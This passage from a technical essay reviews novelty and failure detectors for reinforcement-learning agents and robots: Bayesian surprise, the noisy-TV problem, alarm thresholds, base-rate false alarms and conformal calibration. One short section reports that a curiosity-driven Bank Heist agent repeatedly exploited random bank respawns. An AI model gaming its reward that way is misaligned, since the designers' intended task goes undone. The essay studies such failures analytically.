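| Freeway: the cars turn invisible | at least 0.99; 0 | at least 0.99; 2 | 0.938; 3 |
| Seaquest: gravity grows stronger | 0.949; 46 | 0.882; 24 | 0.390; 157 |
| Boxing: one of the player's arms stops working | 0.708; 53 | 0.605; 23 | 0.505; 348 |
| Grid world: lava appears around the goal | 0.732; 0.1 | 0.765; 0.2 | 0.760; 0 |
| Cart and pole: a much heavier pole | 0.774; 49 | 0.522; 44 | 0.890; 6 |
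| Four-legged robot: heavily damped joints | 0.507; 113 | 0.415; 53 | 0.489; 103 |

In ordinary play the bound's false alarm rate was at most 1% in every environment, while RIQN's averaged 31% on the Atari games and 27.5% on the simulated bodies. The paper doesn't specify whether these rates are per step or per episode, so the delays are hard to interpret. If they are per step, a detector that fired at random on 27.5% of steps would have an average delay of 2.6 steps, and one that fired on 1% would have an average delay of 99. In that case, RIQN's quick alarm on the cart and pole is weak evidence that it can detect the change, because its false alarm rate there reached 68%. The bound's delay of 113 steps on the damped joints would be about what chance gives, and the AUROC of 0.507 is also near chance.

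The bound is also less reliable on some other world models. On three changes to Freeway, a version for a transformer-based world model had AUROCs between 0.681 and 0.876, while the DreamerV2 version had AUROCs of at least 0.985.

In a further test, the researchers disabled the goal in the grid world and counted a step as novel only if the agent interacted with that goal. The detector's accuracy was 0.49. It often fired at the door instead, correctly flagging a new view that had nothing to do with the disabled goal. The trained agent always crossed the map from left to right and had no reason to look back, so its world model had never learned what the far side of the door looks like. When the researchers trained the agent from both sides of the map, accuracy rose to 0.91.

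### What a coin toss can teach

Zollicoffer and colleagues based their score on Bayesian surprise, which measures how much an observation changes a belief. An improbable observation may not change a belief at all. For example, any particular long sequence of flips of a coin known to be fair is improbable, but seeing it doesn't change the belief that the coin is fair.

Someone who knows nothing about a coin might consider every chance of heads θ between 0 and 1 equally plausible. The first toss lands heads with probability ½, so it carries one bit of information, or 0.69 nats. It also multiplies the density at each θ by 2θ, and the divergence of the new belief from the old one is

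∫₀¹ 2θ ln(2θ) dθ = ln 2 − ½ ≈ 0.19 nats

Suppose the coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. The next toss is no more predictable than the first and still carries one bit. But the belief has narrowed to values close to ½, so the toss moves it by only about 0.0005 nats. After n tosses of a fair coin, the next toss moves the belief by roughly 1/(2n) nats.

*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* splits the improbability of an observation, in nats, into the Bayesian surprise and the uncertainty that remains after the update. These are 0.19 and 0.50 for the first toss, and 0.0005 and 0.6926 for the later one. The size of the surprise also depends on the direction in which the divergence is measured. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) measures the divergence of the old belief from the new one, which gives 0.31 nats for the first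 toss instead of 0.19, so a threshold set under one definition would be wrong under the other.

The subject of the belief matters more for a detector. The 0.0005 figure is for a belief about the coin's bias, a lasting property that the observer has nearly finished learning. A belief about which face is up goes from 50% to certainty on every toss, a change of 0.69 nats, however long the observer has watched. DreamerV2's latent state describes the current frame, so its surprise is of this second kind and does not fade with practice.

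The bound only partly compensates. If the car appears in a random lane every time, each lane still has a 25% probability even given a perfect history. The surprise equals the limit of 1.22 nats, so any small error in the predictions could trigger an alarm. Predictable objects elsewhere in the frame would widen the margin between the surprise and the limit.

### The noisy television

Researchers who reward agents for curiosity encountered this problem before anyone used world models to detect novel states. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) gave agents a reward of −log p(next observation), which is high when the agent predicts the next observation poorly. In a maze of nine rooms with a goal in the farthest one, agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents that also received the curiosity reward typically learned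 to reach it every time.

The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Even a perfect model of the television would not remove the attraction, because the average reward would then be

Σ p log(1/p)

which is the entropy of the next picture. A television with 64 equally likely channels pays six bits at every press. A corridor pays nothing once the agent has learned what it looks like.

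*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a 30 by 30 grid in which each cell displays 200 binary pixels. In one half of the grid the patterns are fixed, and in the other half each visit shows a new random pattern. The best guess for a random pixel is ½, so even a fully trained model has an error of √(200 × 0.25) ≈ 7.07 on every visit to the random half. With the original form of curiosity, which rewards prediction error, the world model still had an average error of 7.11 on the fixed cells after 35,000 steps. That is no better than guessing ½ for every pixel, so the agent had evidently spent very little time in the fixed half.

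An alarm based on prediction error has the same flaw. Even if a model has learned the predictable half perfectly, a threshold of 4 would raise an alarm on every step in the random half. An operator could stop these alarms by raising the threshold just above 7.07, but the detector would then miss any change to fewer than 50 of the 200 pixels in a predictable cell, because flipping n pixels there produces an error of only √n.

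### Subtracting chance from the error

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, train a network to predict both the next observation and the variance around that prediction. The loss for one value is, up to constants,

(error)² / σ² + log σ²

which is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error. Their curiosity reward is the squared error minus the predicted variance. For one of the random pixels it is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so the television no longer pays.

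In a set of connected rooms, agents with this reward explored almost as widely with a television as without one, while agents rewarded for the plain error visited far fewer places. The method also did best on Mario and Space Invaders with a television added. Random network distillation, the copying error from the section on answer selection, was vulnerable to the television there, probably because it showed so many different pictures.

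Bank Heist, an Atari game about a getaway car, contains a natural trap for agents rewarded for plain prediction error. Banks reappear at random places whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back, so one such agent drove in and out continually, dropping dynamite as it went. Banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, which raised the game score even though the agent was exploring less of the maze. Subtracting the predicted variance from the reward stopped this behavior but lowered the score.

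The weak point of this method as an alarm is its predicted variance, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues note may be unreliable on unfamiliar data. If a network predicts a variance of 9 in a new state, an error of 2.5 gives a score of 2.5² − 9 = −2.75, and the detector attributes the error to randomness rather than lack of knowledge. *Position* (2025) similarly argues that too little data can distort estimates of randomness, so current methods mix uncertainty from randomness with uncertainty from lack of knowledge.

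Ensembles avoid the need to estimate the noise. Members trained on the random half of the grid should all predict about ½ for each pixel, so they agree even though their errors stay large. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes Plan2Explore, an agent that seeks out states where such an ensemble disagrees. Agreement can also be misleading, as the speed example showed, and *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports another case in Dreamer-type models. When the model predicts many steps ahead, its latent states drift back towards well-known regions. Disagreement then shrinks while the predicted future departs further from the real one, so a long plan through unfamiliar states could look safer than a short one.

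A third approach rewards improvement in prediction, since errors on a random screen never shrink. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) develops this approach for exploration. It works poorly as an alarm, because a single visit can't show whether the error would shrink with practice, and a robot at the edge of something dangerous may get only one visit.

### Rare events and a changed coin

Most of these scores fail on rare random events. In *STORI*, Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) changed Bank Heist so that the car jumped to another city with a probability of 0.001 per step. In a probe of 1,000 steps, the true variance of the states rose by about 300, while the variance predicted by two world models rose by 0.005 and 0.012. A probe of that length contains only one jump on average, so the measurement depends on very few events, but the models had clearly learned almost nothing about the jumps.

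Learning the right variance would not help much. A 100-unit jump with a 0.001 chance per step adds about 10 to the variance at every step (0.001 × 100²), but the squared error when the car jumps is 10,000, so subtracting 10 would still trigger the alarm. About 63% of ordinary 1,000-step episodes would include at least one jump and therefore a false alarm. Zollicoffer and colleagues used random teleports as one of the novelties in their grid world and detected them with an AUROC of 0.992. Random jumps count as novel there but as ordinary chance here only because the training histories differ.

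Scores can also miss a change in the amount of randomness. Suppose somebody replaces a fair coin, after 1,000 tosses, with a two-headed one, which then lands heads 20 times in a row. Under the old belief, that sequence has a surprisal of 20 bits, the same as any other sequence of 20 tosses. The squared error minus the variance is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 on every toss. Bayesian surprise is at most 0.0005 nats per toss, because a belief based on 1,000 tosses hardly moves. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) describes this as growing "stubborn" and warns that it can hide rare but meaningful anomalies.

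If the observer updates on all 20 tosses at once, the belief moves by 0.19 nats, as much as on the first toss of an unknown coin. A better remedy is to include the swap among the hypotheses, though, as with lava, somebody has to think of it first. An observer who gave the swap a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 would put it at about 51% after ten heads and 99.9% after 20.

An agent has to estimate both how noisy the world is and how fast it is changing. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* (Piray and Daw, 2021) shows that each estimate depends on the other. If a run of large errors comes from more noise, the agent should give each observation less weight, but if it comes from a real change, the agent should give each one more. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) uses a world model's surprise to reduce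 the effect of noise on simulated cars. Discounting surprising observations is sensible when a sensor is faulty but dangerous when there is a new obstacle, and an agent can't distinguish the two cases from a surprise score alone.

### A new room with familiar walls

Even a real change may cause no surprise. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, trained four world models in a first-person maze and then opened a sealed room. Its walls looked like those elsewhere, so the models predicted its frames confidently. The AUROC of KL surprise for detecting the new room was 0.24, 0.52, 0.27 and 0.37, so for three of the four models, surprise tended to be lower in the new room than in the rest of the maze. An ensemble of DreamerV3 models did no better, at 0.21.

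Their own method, LucidWM, has the network estimate how much evidence S supports each prediction, separately from the prediction itself, and defines

doubt = 2 / (2 + S)

Ideally, S equals the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state, so doubt is 1 with no visits and 0.2 after eight. By this measure, a standard DreamerV3 treats every prediction as if it had 198 observations behind it. Training penalizes evidence that the data do not support, and the AUROC for the new room rose to between 0.77 and 0.96. The network can compute doubt for an action before the agent takes it, and in a test with 20 falls, the alarm came before every fall.

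LucidWM also raised an alarm in a room where the researchers had only repainted the walls. In a demonstration, the agent turned back from a repainted dead end and reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362. Repainting the room did not make the reward there any less valid. Turning back helped because the room was a dead end, and the same alarm would have delayed the agent if the goal had been inside.

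A better world model can make a bad reward harder to notice. An agent trained on maps with lava would predict the lava accurately, so encountering it would cause almost no surprise. Likewise, a robot vacuum cleaner that has learned how loose grains behave will correctly predict that it will suck up a child's sand picture. DreamerV2 also predicts the reward, but this gives no warning either, because the designed reward counts the sand as dust and the prediction is correct.

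## Fifteen detectors on six control tasks: thresholds and false alarms

Someone has to decide how high a detector's score must go before the agent stops, whether the detector measures surprise, uncertainty or distance. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) follows its LunarLander benchmark with a comparison of fifteen detectors on six tasks. It reports how often each detector raises a false alarm and how late its alarms come, which is enough to work out what an operator would face.

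### Six tasks and four faults

The tasks are LunarLander; Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm; HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, where simulated bodies learn to run; and a small version of the video game Breakout. The researchers trained ten policies for each task and repeated the whole procedure for each policy, using 30 ordinary runs to fit the detectors, 20 to learn how scores vary over a run, 20 to set thresholds and 20 for testing. Runs last 500 or 1,000 steps, and each fault starts a third of the way through.

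The researchers fixed five severity levels for each fault before running any detector, so that they couldn't pick levels that made a detector look good. Of the 54 combinations of task and fault, 15 failed this stage, for example because a stronger setting sometimes had a weaker effect. The main results cover only the four faults that passed in all six tasks: sensor noise, sensor dropout, a shift in the average and spread of all readings, and a stuck control. Three of these were almost perfectly detectable on LunarLander. Delayed observations, which mostly went undetected there, were left out because they failed in four of the six tasks. The averages below are therefore for faults that are fairly easy to detect.

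### Ordinary runs that look faulty

A detector's scores change during a run even without a fault. For example, a lander descends, touches down and comes to rest, and a network predicts some of these phases less well than others. A comparison of scores before and after a fault in the same run can therefore reflect these ordinary changes as well as the fault.

In the earlier LunarLander study, Mittag and colleagues measured this effect by labelling every step from 166 onwards as faulty in flights that had no fault. A detector that tracks how fast neighbouring trajectories separate distinguished these steps from the earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.812. Five others reached between 0.64 and 0.68. On the six tasks, eight of the fifteen detectors, including the eventual winner, appeared to detect faults in ordinary runs.

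Matched-time scoring removes the effect by pairing each faulty run with a twin that has the same random seed and no fault. The researchers compare the two runs' scores only at the same step, such as step 300 in both. A detector that only counted steps would get an AUROC of 1 on the before-and-after test and 0.5 on the matched one. On LunarLander's real faults, the trajectory-separation detector's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539 with matched-time scoring.

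The choice of test also affects which ideas look useful. Letting the detector use the agent's actions seemed to add 0.09 to the AUROC in a pilot with one policy and before-and-after scoring, but it added 0.010 with ten policies and matched times.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in tests of failure monitors for simulated robot arms. Every failed run lasted until the 220-step time limit, so run length alone separated failures from successes perfectly. One monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when the researchers restricted it to the early part of each run.

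Matched-time scoring corrects the measurement, but it doesn't correct the alarms on a working robot, which has no matching fault-free run for comparison. If the robot's ordinary scores rise late in a run, a fixed threshold will produce false alarms then.

### How the winning score works

The winning detector trains two small networks on ordinary runs. The forward network predicts the next state from the current state and action. The backward network predicts the previous state from the next state and the same action. The typical size of each network's errors on ordinary data turns its prediction into a probability density, q_f for the forward network and q_b for the backward one. The score then takes three steps:

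i = log q_f(next state | state, action) − log q_b(state | next state, action)

z = |i − μ(t)| / σ(t)

score = average of the last 20 values of z

Here μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of i at step t of ordinary runs. Suppose they are 1 and 0.5 at step 100 of a flight, and 4 and 2 at step 300, when the legs are touching the ground. If i is 5, z is 8 at step 100 but 0.5 at step 300.

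The second line ignores the sign because a fault can raise or lower i. On Breakout, the absolute deviation gave an AUROC of 0.922, compared with 0.491 for i and 0.548 for its negative. The correction for each step requires runs that follow a common timetable. It would not suit a vacuum cleaner that starts in a different room every day, because what happens at step 300 would vary too much between runs.

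The comparison of forward and backward predictions came from statistical physics, where it measures how irreversible a process is. Removing the backward network, while keeping the same correction and averaging, did not significantly change the AUROC and raised alarms 2.2 steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend this simpler version.

Averaging over 20 steps added 0.040 to the AUROC at the middle severity, much more than the 0.009 added by the correction for each step. The detector led next-state prediction, the ensemble that did best on LunarLander, by 0.041. Next-state prediction scored single steps without averaging, so much of that lead may come from the averaging.

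### False alarms at 95% detection

The table gives averages over the six tasks, the four faults and all five severities.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarm rate per step at 95% detection | Average delay at the 5% threshold (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward likelihood | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| DEXTER (many statistics per feature) | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 |
| Next-state prediction | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
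| Windowed statistics | 0.898 | 22.1% | 38.9 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| Running total of deviations | 0.740 | 50.5% | 182.5 |
| Kernel density | 0.715 | 60.8% | 47.2 |

Kernel density beat Mahalanobis distance on LunarLander's eight features, with an AUROC of 0.816 against 0.753, but did worse on Humanoid's 45 features, with 0.666 against 0.959.

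The false alarm rates and delays in the last two columns use different thresholds. For the false alarm rates, the researchers chose the threshold that caught 95% of faulty steps, which an engineer could do only with examples of the faults in advance. For the delays, they used the 95th percentile of scores from ordinary calibration runs, which requires no faulty data. About 5% of ordinary steps therefore exceed this second threshold.

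A detector that fired at that rate by chance, on a random 5% of steps, would have an average delay of 19 steps, and ten of the fifteen detectors were slower than that. Their false alarms presumably come in long bursts separated by quiet stretches, and each fault they miss counts as a delay of hundreds of steps. (Some papers leave out the misses. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), for instance, averages the alarm time only over failures that raised an alarm, which would make a monitor that quickly caught one failure in ten and missed the rest look better than it is.) The winner's delay of 11.1 steps is only about 8 steps shorter than the delay from random alarms.

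### From steps to episodes

A 5% rate per step means about 50 alarms in 1,000 ordinary steps. If a robot stopped at each one, it would hardly ever finish a run. Suppose instead that the operator will accept a false alarm in 5% of ordinary 1,000-step runs. If steps were independent, the rate p per step would have to satisfy

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.005%, or one false alarm in about 20,000 steps. That is a thousand times stricter than the threshold in the study. The 20 calibration runs contain at most 20,000 steps, so such a threshold would depend on roughly one score.

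Two neighbouring averages over 20 steps share 19 of their values, so false alarms tend to come in bursts. If every burst lasted 20 steps, 50 alarming steps would amount to two or three separate alarms per run, and the operator could allow about 0.1% per step. Nobody knows the length of the bursts in advance, so it is better to count the runs that contain a false alarm. Nasvytis and colleagues record the highest value their alarm statistic reaches in each ordinary run and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those maxima, aiming for false alarms in 1% of runs.

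This requires no assumption about how the steps depend on one another, but it needs many runs because each run supplies only one number. The next ordinary run will exceed the highest of 20 maxima about one time in 21, so 20 runs are too few for a 1% false-alarm target.

### When novelty is rare

Even a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. If a fraction r of steps are novel, d is the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

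rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

Suppose one step in 10,000 is novel. In 10,000 steps, the best detector in the table would average 0.95 correct alarms and 1,280 false ones, so about one alarm in 1,350 would be right. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.1% and detection stayed at 95%, about one in 12 would be right. For half the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. Raising detection from 95% to 100% would hardly change any of these figures.

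Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that monitors computer networks for attacks. He imagined a small site that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two attacks, each affecting about ten records. If the records are grouped in tens, and a detector catches every attack and raises a false alarm on one group in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of attacks, 58% of its alarms are still real. But if it raises a false alarm on one group in 1,000, only 2% are real, even if it catches every attack. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, not missed attacks, limit such systems.

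He also argued that a person who receives mostly false alarms will soon ignore them all. His evidence came from studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, since nobody had tested this with computer security staff. The studies suggested to him that most operators would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false.

A larger share of alarms is correct when an operator counts runs rather than steps. If novel steps come in stretches of 100, one novel step in 10,000 means one affected run in every 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps. If a detector caught every affected run and raised a false alarm in 5% of the others, about one in 51 of its alarms would be correct. Someone could check 51 alarms if each check took a minute and the robot could wait safely.

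All these figures are too optimistic for a designed reward, because an alarm counts as correct whenever the state is novel. If the reward misleads the agent in only one novel state out of ten, the one in 1,350 falls to about one in 13,500, and the one in 12 falls to one in 115.

None of the fifteen detectors uses the reward. To check this, Mittag and colleagues changed only the rewards in some recordings, and the transition detectors' scores stayed identical to the last digit. A running-total detector that did use the reward detected the change, and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.96 as the change grew. But it would detect only unusual reward values, so it would miss the child's sand picture.

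### Averages and running totals

Averaging scores over several steps reduces false alarms because random variation partly cancels. Suppose a fault raises the average score by half a standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, a single step gives an AUROC of 0.64. Averaging 20 independent steps divides the standard deviation by √20, or about 4.5, and raises the AUROC to 0.94.

Real scores are correlated, so the gain is smaller. At the middle severity, lengthening the window from one step to 20 raised the winning detector's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and its delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps.

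The delay grows because, just after a fault, the window still contains scores from before it. If the fault adds 3 to each score and the threshold lies 1 above normal, a detector that scores single steps fires at once. A detector that averages over 20 steps fires on the seventh faulty step, when the average has risen by 7 × 3/20 = 1.05. A single strange step raises that average by only 0.15, which is too little to trigger the detector.

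A cumulative sum keeps a running total instead of a fixed window:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā − k)

Aₜ is the current score, Ā is its ordinary average and k is a small amount of slack. Suppose Ā is 1, k is 0.5 and the threshold is 5. If a fault raises the score to 2, the total grows by 0.5 a step and reaches the threshold in ten steps. If the score jumps to 6, the total passes the threshold in two steps. A lasting rise to 1.4 never increases the total, because it stays within the slack.

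Nasvytis and colleagues use no slack, so even a slight lasting change can accumulate. But the total also drifts upwards by chance, and further in longer runs. If it behaves like a random walk, its peaks in 2,000-step runs are about three times as high as in 200-step runs, so a threshold set on the short runs would be far too low for the long ones. Their printed algorithm also lets the total fall below zero when the threshold is being set, but not when the detector is in use. For a random walk, this mismatch would nearly double the intended 1% false alarm rate.

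DEXTER is designed for faults that look harmless at any single step, such as a smudge on a lens that shifts every reading the same way. In the simplest test, the noise stayed the same size, but each value began to depend on the one before. Next-state prediction had an AUROC of 0.51, and even with a running total it raised no alarm in 200 steps. DEXTER with a running total raised one after about 20 steps.

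Sudden, severe changes to a cart and pole gave the opposite result. Next-state prediction with a running total raised the alarm within three steps, while DEXTER with a running total took at least 50.

Running totals did poorly on the six tasks. Adding one to DEXTER increased its detection delay from 46.4 to 131.8 steps. The researchers set the threshold for the running total from its maxima in ordinary runs, yet the total still exceeded it on 4.2% of ordinary steps, close to the 5% for the other detectors. Once a running total has climbed, it probably stays high for a long time, so a few runs can account for most of the steps above the threshold.

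### A threshold at the highest ordinary score

The July 2026 LunarLander study shows how much a threshold can change a detector's usefulness. Mittag and colleagues set most thresholds at a high percentile of ordinary scores, but for next-state prediction they used the highest score on held-out ordinary steps. The next-state prediction detector had the best average AUROC of the eight detectors but the slowest alarms, with an average delay of 272 steps out of a possible 334.

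When every movement became larger, next-state prediction took 297 steps to raise an alarm, while windowed statistics, with an AUROC only 0.028 lower, took 27. When movements grew only while the main engine fired, next-state prediction raised no alarm before the run ended. In the six-task study, which set the threshold at the 95th percentile, next-state prediction took 12.5 steps on average. The faults differ, so the two delays are not directly comparable, but the threshold probably explains part of such a large gap.

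The strict rule was reasonable because a new ordinary score exceeds the highest of 10,000 earlier ones about once in 10,000 steps, which is roughly the false alarm rate needed according to the base-rate calculation. With this score, keeping false alarms that rare causes the long delay.

A better objection is that nobody chooses the false alarm rate. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of 1,000 averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100,000 about 4.4. Collecting more ordinary data therefore tends to raise the threshold, which reduces false alarms but delays true ones. One extreme reading in the calibration data can also set the threshold so high that the alarm never goes off.

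### What a false alarm costs

The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. In the study by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, the monitors predict whether a robot arm will fail at its task, and an alarm makes the robot stop, reset and start again. The researchers measure penalties in resets and count the time of a typical successful run as a tenth of a reset.

For one policy, 13.7% of runs failed, and a simple monitor that counts the time since the arm last moved caught 88% of these failures. It caught them late, so each correct alarm saved only 87 steps, equivalent to 0.09 of a reset. Each false alarm wasted the equivalent of 1.24 resets, including the new attempt. In 100 runs, the 12 correct alarms saved less than one false alarm wasted. To avoid a net loss, the monitor could raise false alarms in at most 1.01% of successful runs. The researchers had aimed for 5%, and the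 rate on new runs was 7.25%. A learned monitor with the same 5% target reached 26.5%.

Even a detector that recognized every failure at the first step would have to limit false alarms to at most 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. Stopping every unfinished run at step 168, without using the sensors, added only 0.004 resets per completed task, compared with 0.084 for the simple monitor.

These figures leave out the damage that alarms can prevent. If each correct alarm also prevented damage worth one reset, the simple monitor's break-even rate would rise from 1% to about 12%. When the researchers replaced the reset with a short scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, backs off and tries again, the overhead from alarms fell by a factor of 3 to 13. Before choosing a threshold, a designer should therefore estimate how bad the worst outcome is and how easily the agent can pause.

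### Alarm rates on real machines

Published false alarm rates are scarce for machines in operation. Spacecraft operators have long used automatic alarms, and *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues, 2018) reports that the most common method was still a fixed limit on each measurement. Two NASA tools with more elaborate methods caught every anomaly that engineers identified on the Space Shuttle mission STS-115. They also flagged many ordinary events, but the paper doesn't give their false alarm rates.

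The volume of data makes the problem worse. The review *Machine Learning for Reliability Engineering and Safety Applications* (2020) warns that even a small false alarm rate would overwhelm spacecraft operators. If software checked each of 1,000 measurements once a minute with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per check, it would raise 1,440 false alarms a day.

Hundman and colleagues set their thresholds by looking for a gap in the scores. A network predicts the next value of each measurement, and the program smooths the prediction errors. It then chooses the threshold that would most reduce the mean and spread of the remaining errors if everything above it were removed, with a penalty for flagging too much. A second check compares the peaks above the threshold and requires a drop of at least 10% from one to the next. In one example, the two highest peaks were 0.0140 and 0.0107, and the highest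 ordinary error was 0.0099. The program kept the first alarm because the drop after it was 23%, and cancelled the second because the drop after it was only 7%. The method needs no examples of faults and doesn't assume a distribution of errors, but it doesn't guarantee a false alarm rate.

Recent robot studies report rates from small numbers of runs. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), monitors on a real robot raised an alarm in 13% of successful episodes. The better monitor's AUROC was 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 1.00. In *RoboMonitor* (2026), the monitor caught 15 of 18 failures in 40 real packing trials and never triggered a recovery by mistake. That is encouraging, but even if all 40 trials count as chances for a false alarm, a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 7% per trial would have about a one in twenty chance of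 raising none.

Some systems are deployed without an anomaly monitor. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a soldering robot that processed 108 motors in a factory before its engineers added one.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* reports false alarms in 8% to 9% of successful episodes in simulation, and in 19% to 37% when several conditions drifted at once. It reports no false alarm rate for the real robot, because only five ordinary runs were available to set the threshold. A new ordinary run would score higher than all five about one time in six, so no threshold based on those scores could hold false alarms to 10%.

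## Robots with conformal alarm thresholds

Several recent robot studies use split conformal calibration, a rule for choosing an alarm threshold from a small number of ordinary runs. Most of the robots imitate human demonstrations, and people steer the others by remote control. None maximizes a reward, so the studies are evidence about thresholds but not about whether a reward still applies in a new state.

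### From ordinary runs to a threshold

The engineer first trains the detector and then collects fresh runs that played no part in the training, which is why the method is called "split". Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, use 19 successful runs for each task. From each run they keep only the peak, the highest score at any step. They sort the peaks from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the peak with rank

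⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here N is the number of runs, α is the target false alarm rate per run, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 runs and a target of 5%, the rank is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 peaks.

A new successful run then raises an alarm only if its peak is higher than the other 19. If the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 runs is equally likely, the new run has a 1 in 20, or 5%, chance of having the highest peak. This holds for any distribution of scores and any dependence between the steps within a run.

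With 18 runs and a 5% target, the formula gives a rank of 19, but there are only 18 peaks. A 5% target therefore needs at least 19 runs, and a 1% target at least 99.

### What 19 runs leave open

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the engineer might have collected. She has only one set, and its highest peak may be unusually low. If all 19 peaks fall below the score that exactly 10% of ordinary runs exceed, so does the threshold, and the true false alarm rate is more than 10%. Each peak has a 90% chance of falling below that score, so the chance that all 19 do is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5% (assuming continuous scores, so there are no ties). By the same calculation, the true rate has a 38% chance of exceeding the 5% target.

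Huang and colleagues calibrate four tasks separately. If the four sets of runs are independent, there is a 44% chance that the actual false-alarm rate exceeds 10% on at least one task. They set a separate threshold for each of two cameras, and the 5% limit on false alarms applies to each camera alone, so an operator who responds to alarms from either camera could get false alarms in up to 10% of successful runs.

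More runs reduce this risk. With 199 runs and the same target, the threshold is the 190th peak, and the chance that the true rate exceeds 10% is below 1%.

### A surgical robot

Two of the four tasks, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, are in simulation. The other two, pulling back tissue and inserting a shunt, are on a real surgical robot with synthetic tissue. For each task, the policy learned to imitate 100 or 250 demonstrations by a single operator.

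The detector is a world model trained on the same demonstrations. Given four recent frames and the next four motor commands, it learns to turn random noise into a compressed code for the frame that should follow. To score a real frame, it runs this process backwards, turning the frame's code into noise. The score is the squared length of that noise, which should be of typical size for an ordinary frame.

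With the wrist camera, the detector caught 306 of 320 failed runs (95.6%) and raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful ones (2.5%). With only 80 successful runs, the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate is wide, from about 0.7% to 8.7%. Across four versions of the model trained with different random seeds, the average detection rate was 93.4% and the average false alarm rate was 4.7%.

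The alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began, not counting the 14 failures the detector missed. The delay was 0.07 seconds when the robot lost its grip on the tissue and 3.44 seconds when the needle started in an unfamiliar position.

The researchers staged 230 of the failures, for example by forcing the gripper open, and the other 90 arose naturally. The wrist-camera detector caught 98.7% of the staged failures but 87.8% of the natural ones. A hospital would mostly face natural failures, so the overall rate of 95.6% probably overstates the share the detector would catch there.

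One of the staged faults was a frozen camera, which keeps repeating an ordinary picture. The wrist-camera detector caught 9 of 10 such runs. A version that didn't receive the motor commands caught only 2, presumably because it had no information indicating that the view should have changed. Huang and colleagues point out that a simple dedicated check might be enough for this fault.

### Two alarms that must agree

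*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which raises an alarm only when two scores are high at the same time. The first is the copying error from random network distillation, computed on the policy's own features. The second measures how scattered the robot's intended actions are. FIPER draws 30 to 256 possible action sequences from the policy, sorts the resulting hand positions into bins and computes their entropy.

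Entropy suits this purpose better than variance. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left, at position −1, or on the right, at +1. If half its planned actions go to each side, the variance is 1 and the entropy is one bit. If the planned actions are spread evenly from −1 to +1, many hit the obstacle. The variance falls to 1/3, but the entropy, computed with 16 bins, rises to four bits.

The combined alarm sounds only when both separate alarms do, so if each keeps its false alarm rate within the target, the combination does too.

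In tests, FIPER raised more false alarms than its conformal thresholds should have allowed. The researchers averaged their results over target false alarm rates from 1% to 10%, with a mean of 5.5%. With constant conformal thresholds, FIPER raised false alarms in 13% of successful runs and caught 59% of failures. When an alarm from either score was enough, the false alarm rate was 57%, although the thresholds should have kept it to at most 11% on average.

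Römer and colleagues explain that many test runs took place under deliberately changed conditions, which the guarantee does not cover. They also trained the copying network on the same runs they used for calibration, although they note that the proof requires separate sets. A network copies its own training runs unusually well, so their peaks and the resulting threshold are too low. The two real-world tasks had only ten calibration runs each, which is too few for a target below 9.1%.

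### Seven runs in a data centre

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) had even fewer runs in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*. A remote technician steers their two-armed robot as it plugs in cables in a data centre. A world model predicts the next views from the gripper cameras and a standard deviation for each part of the prediction. The score is the average of these standard deviations.

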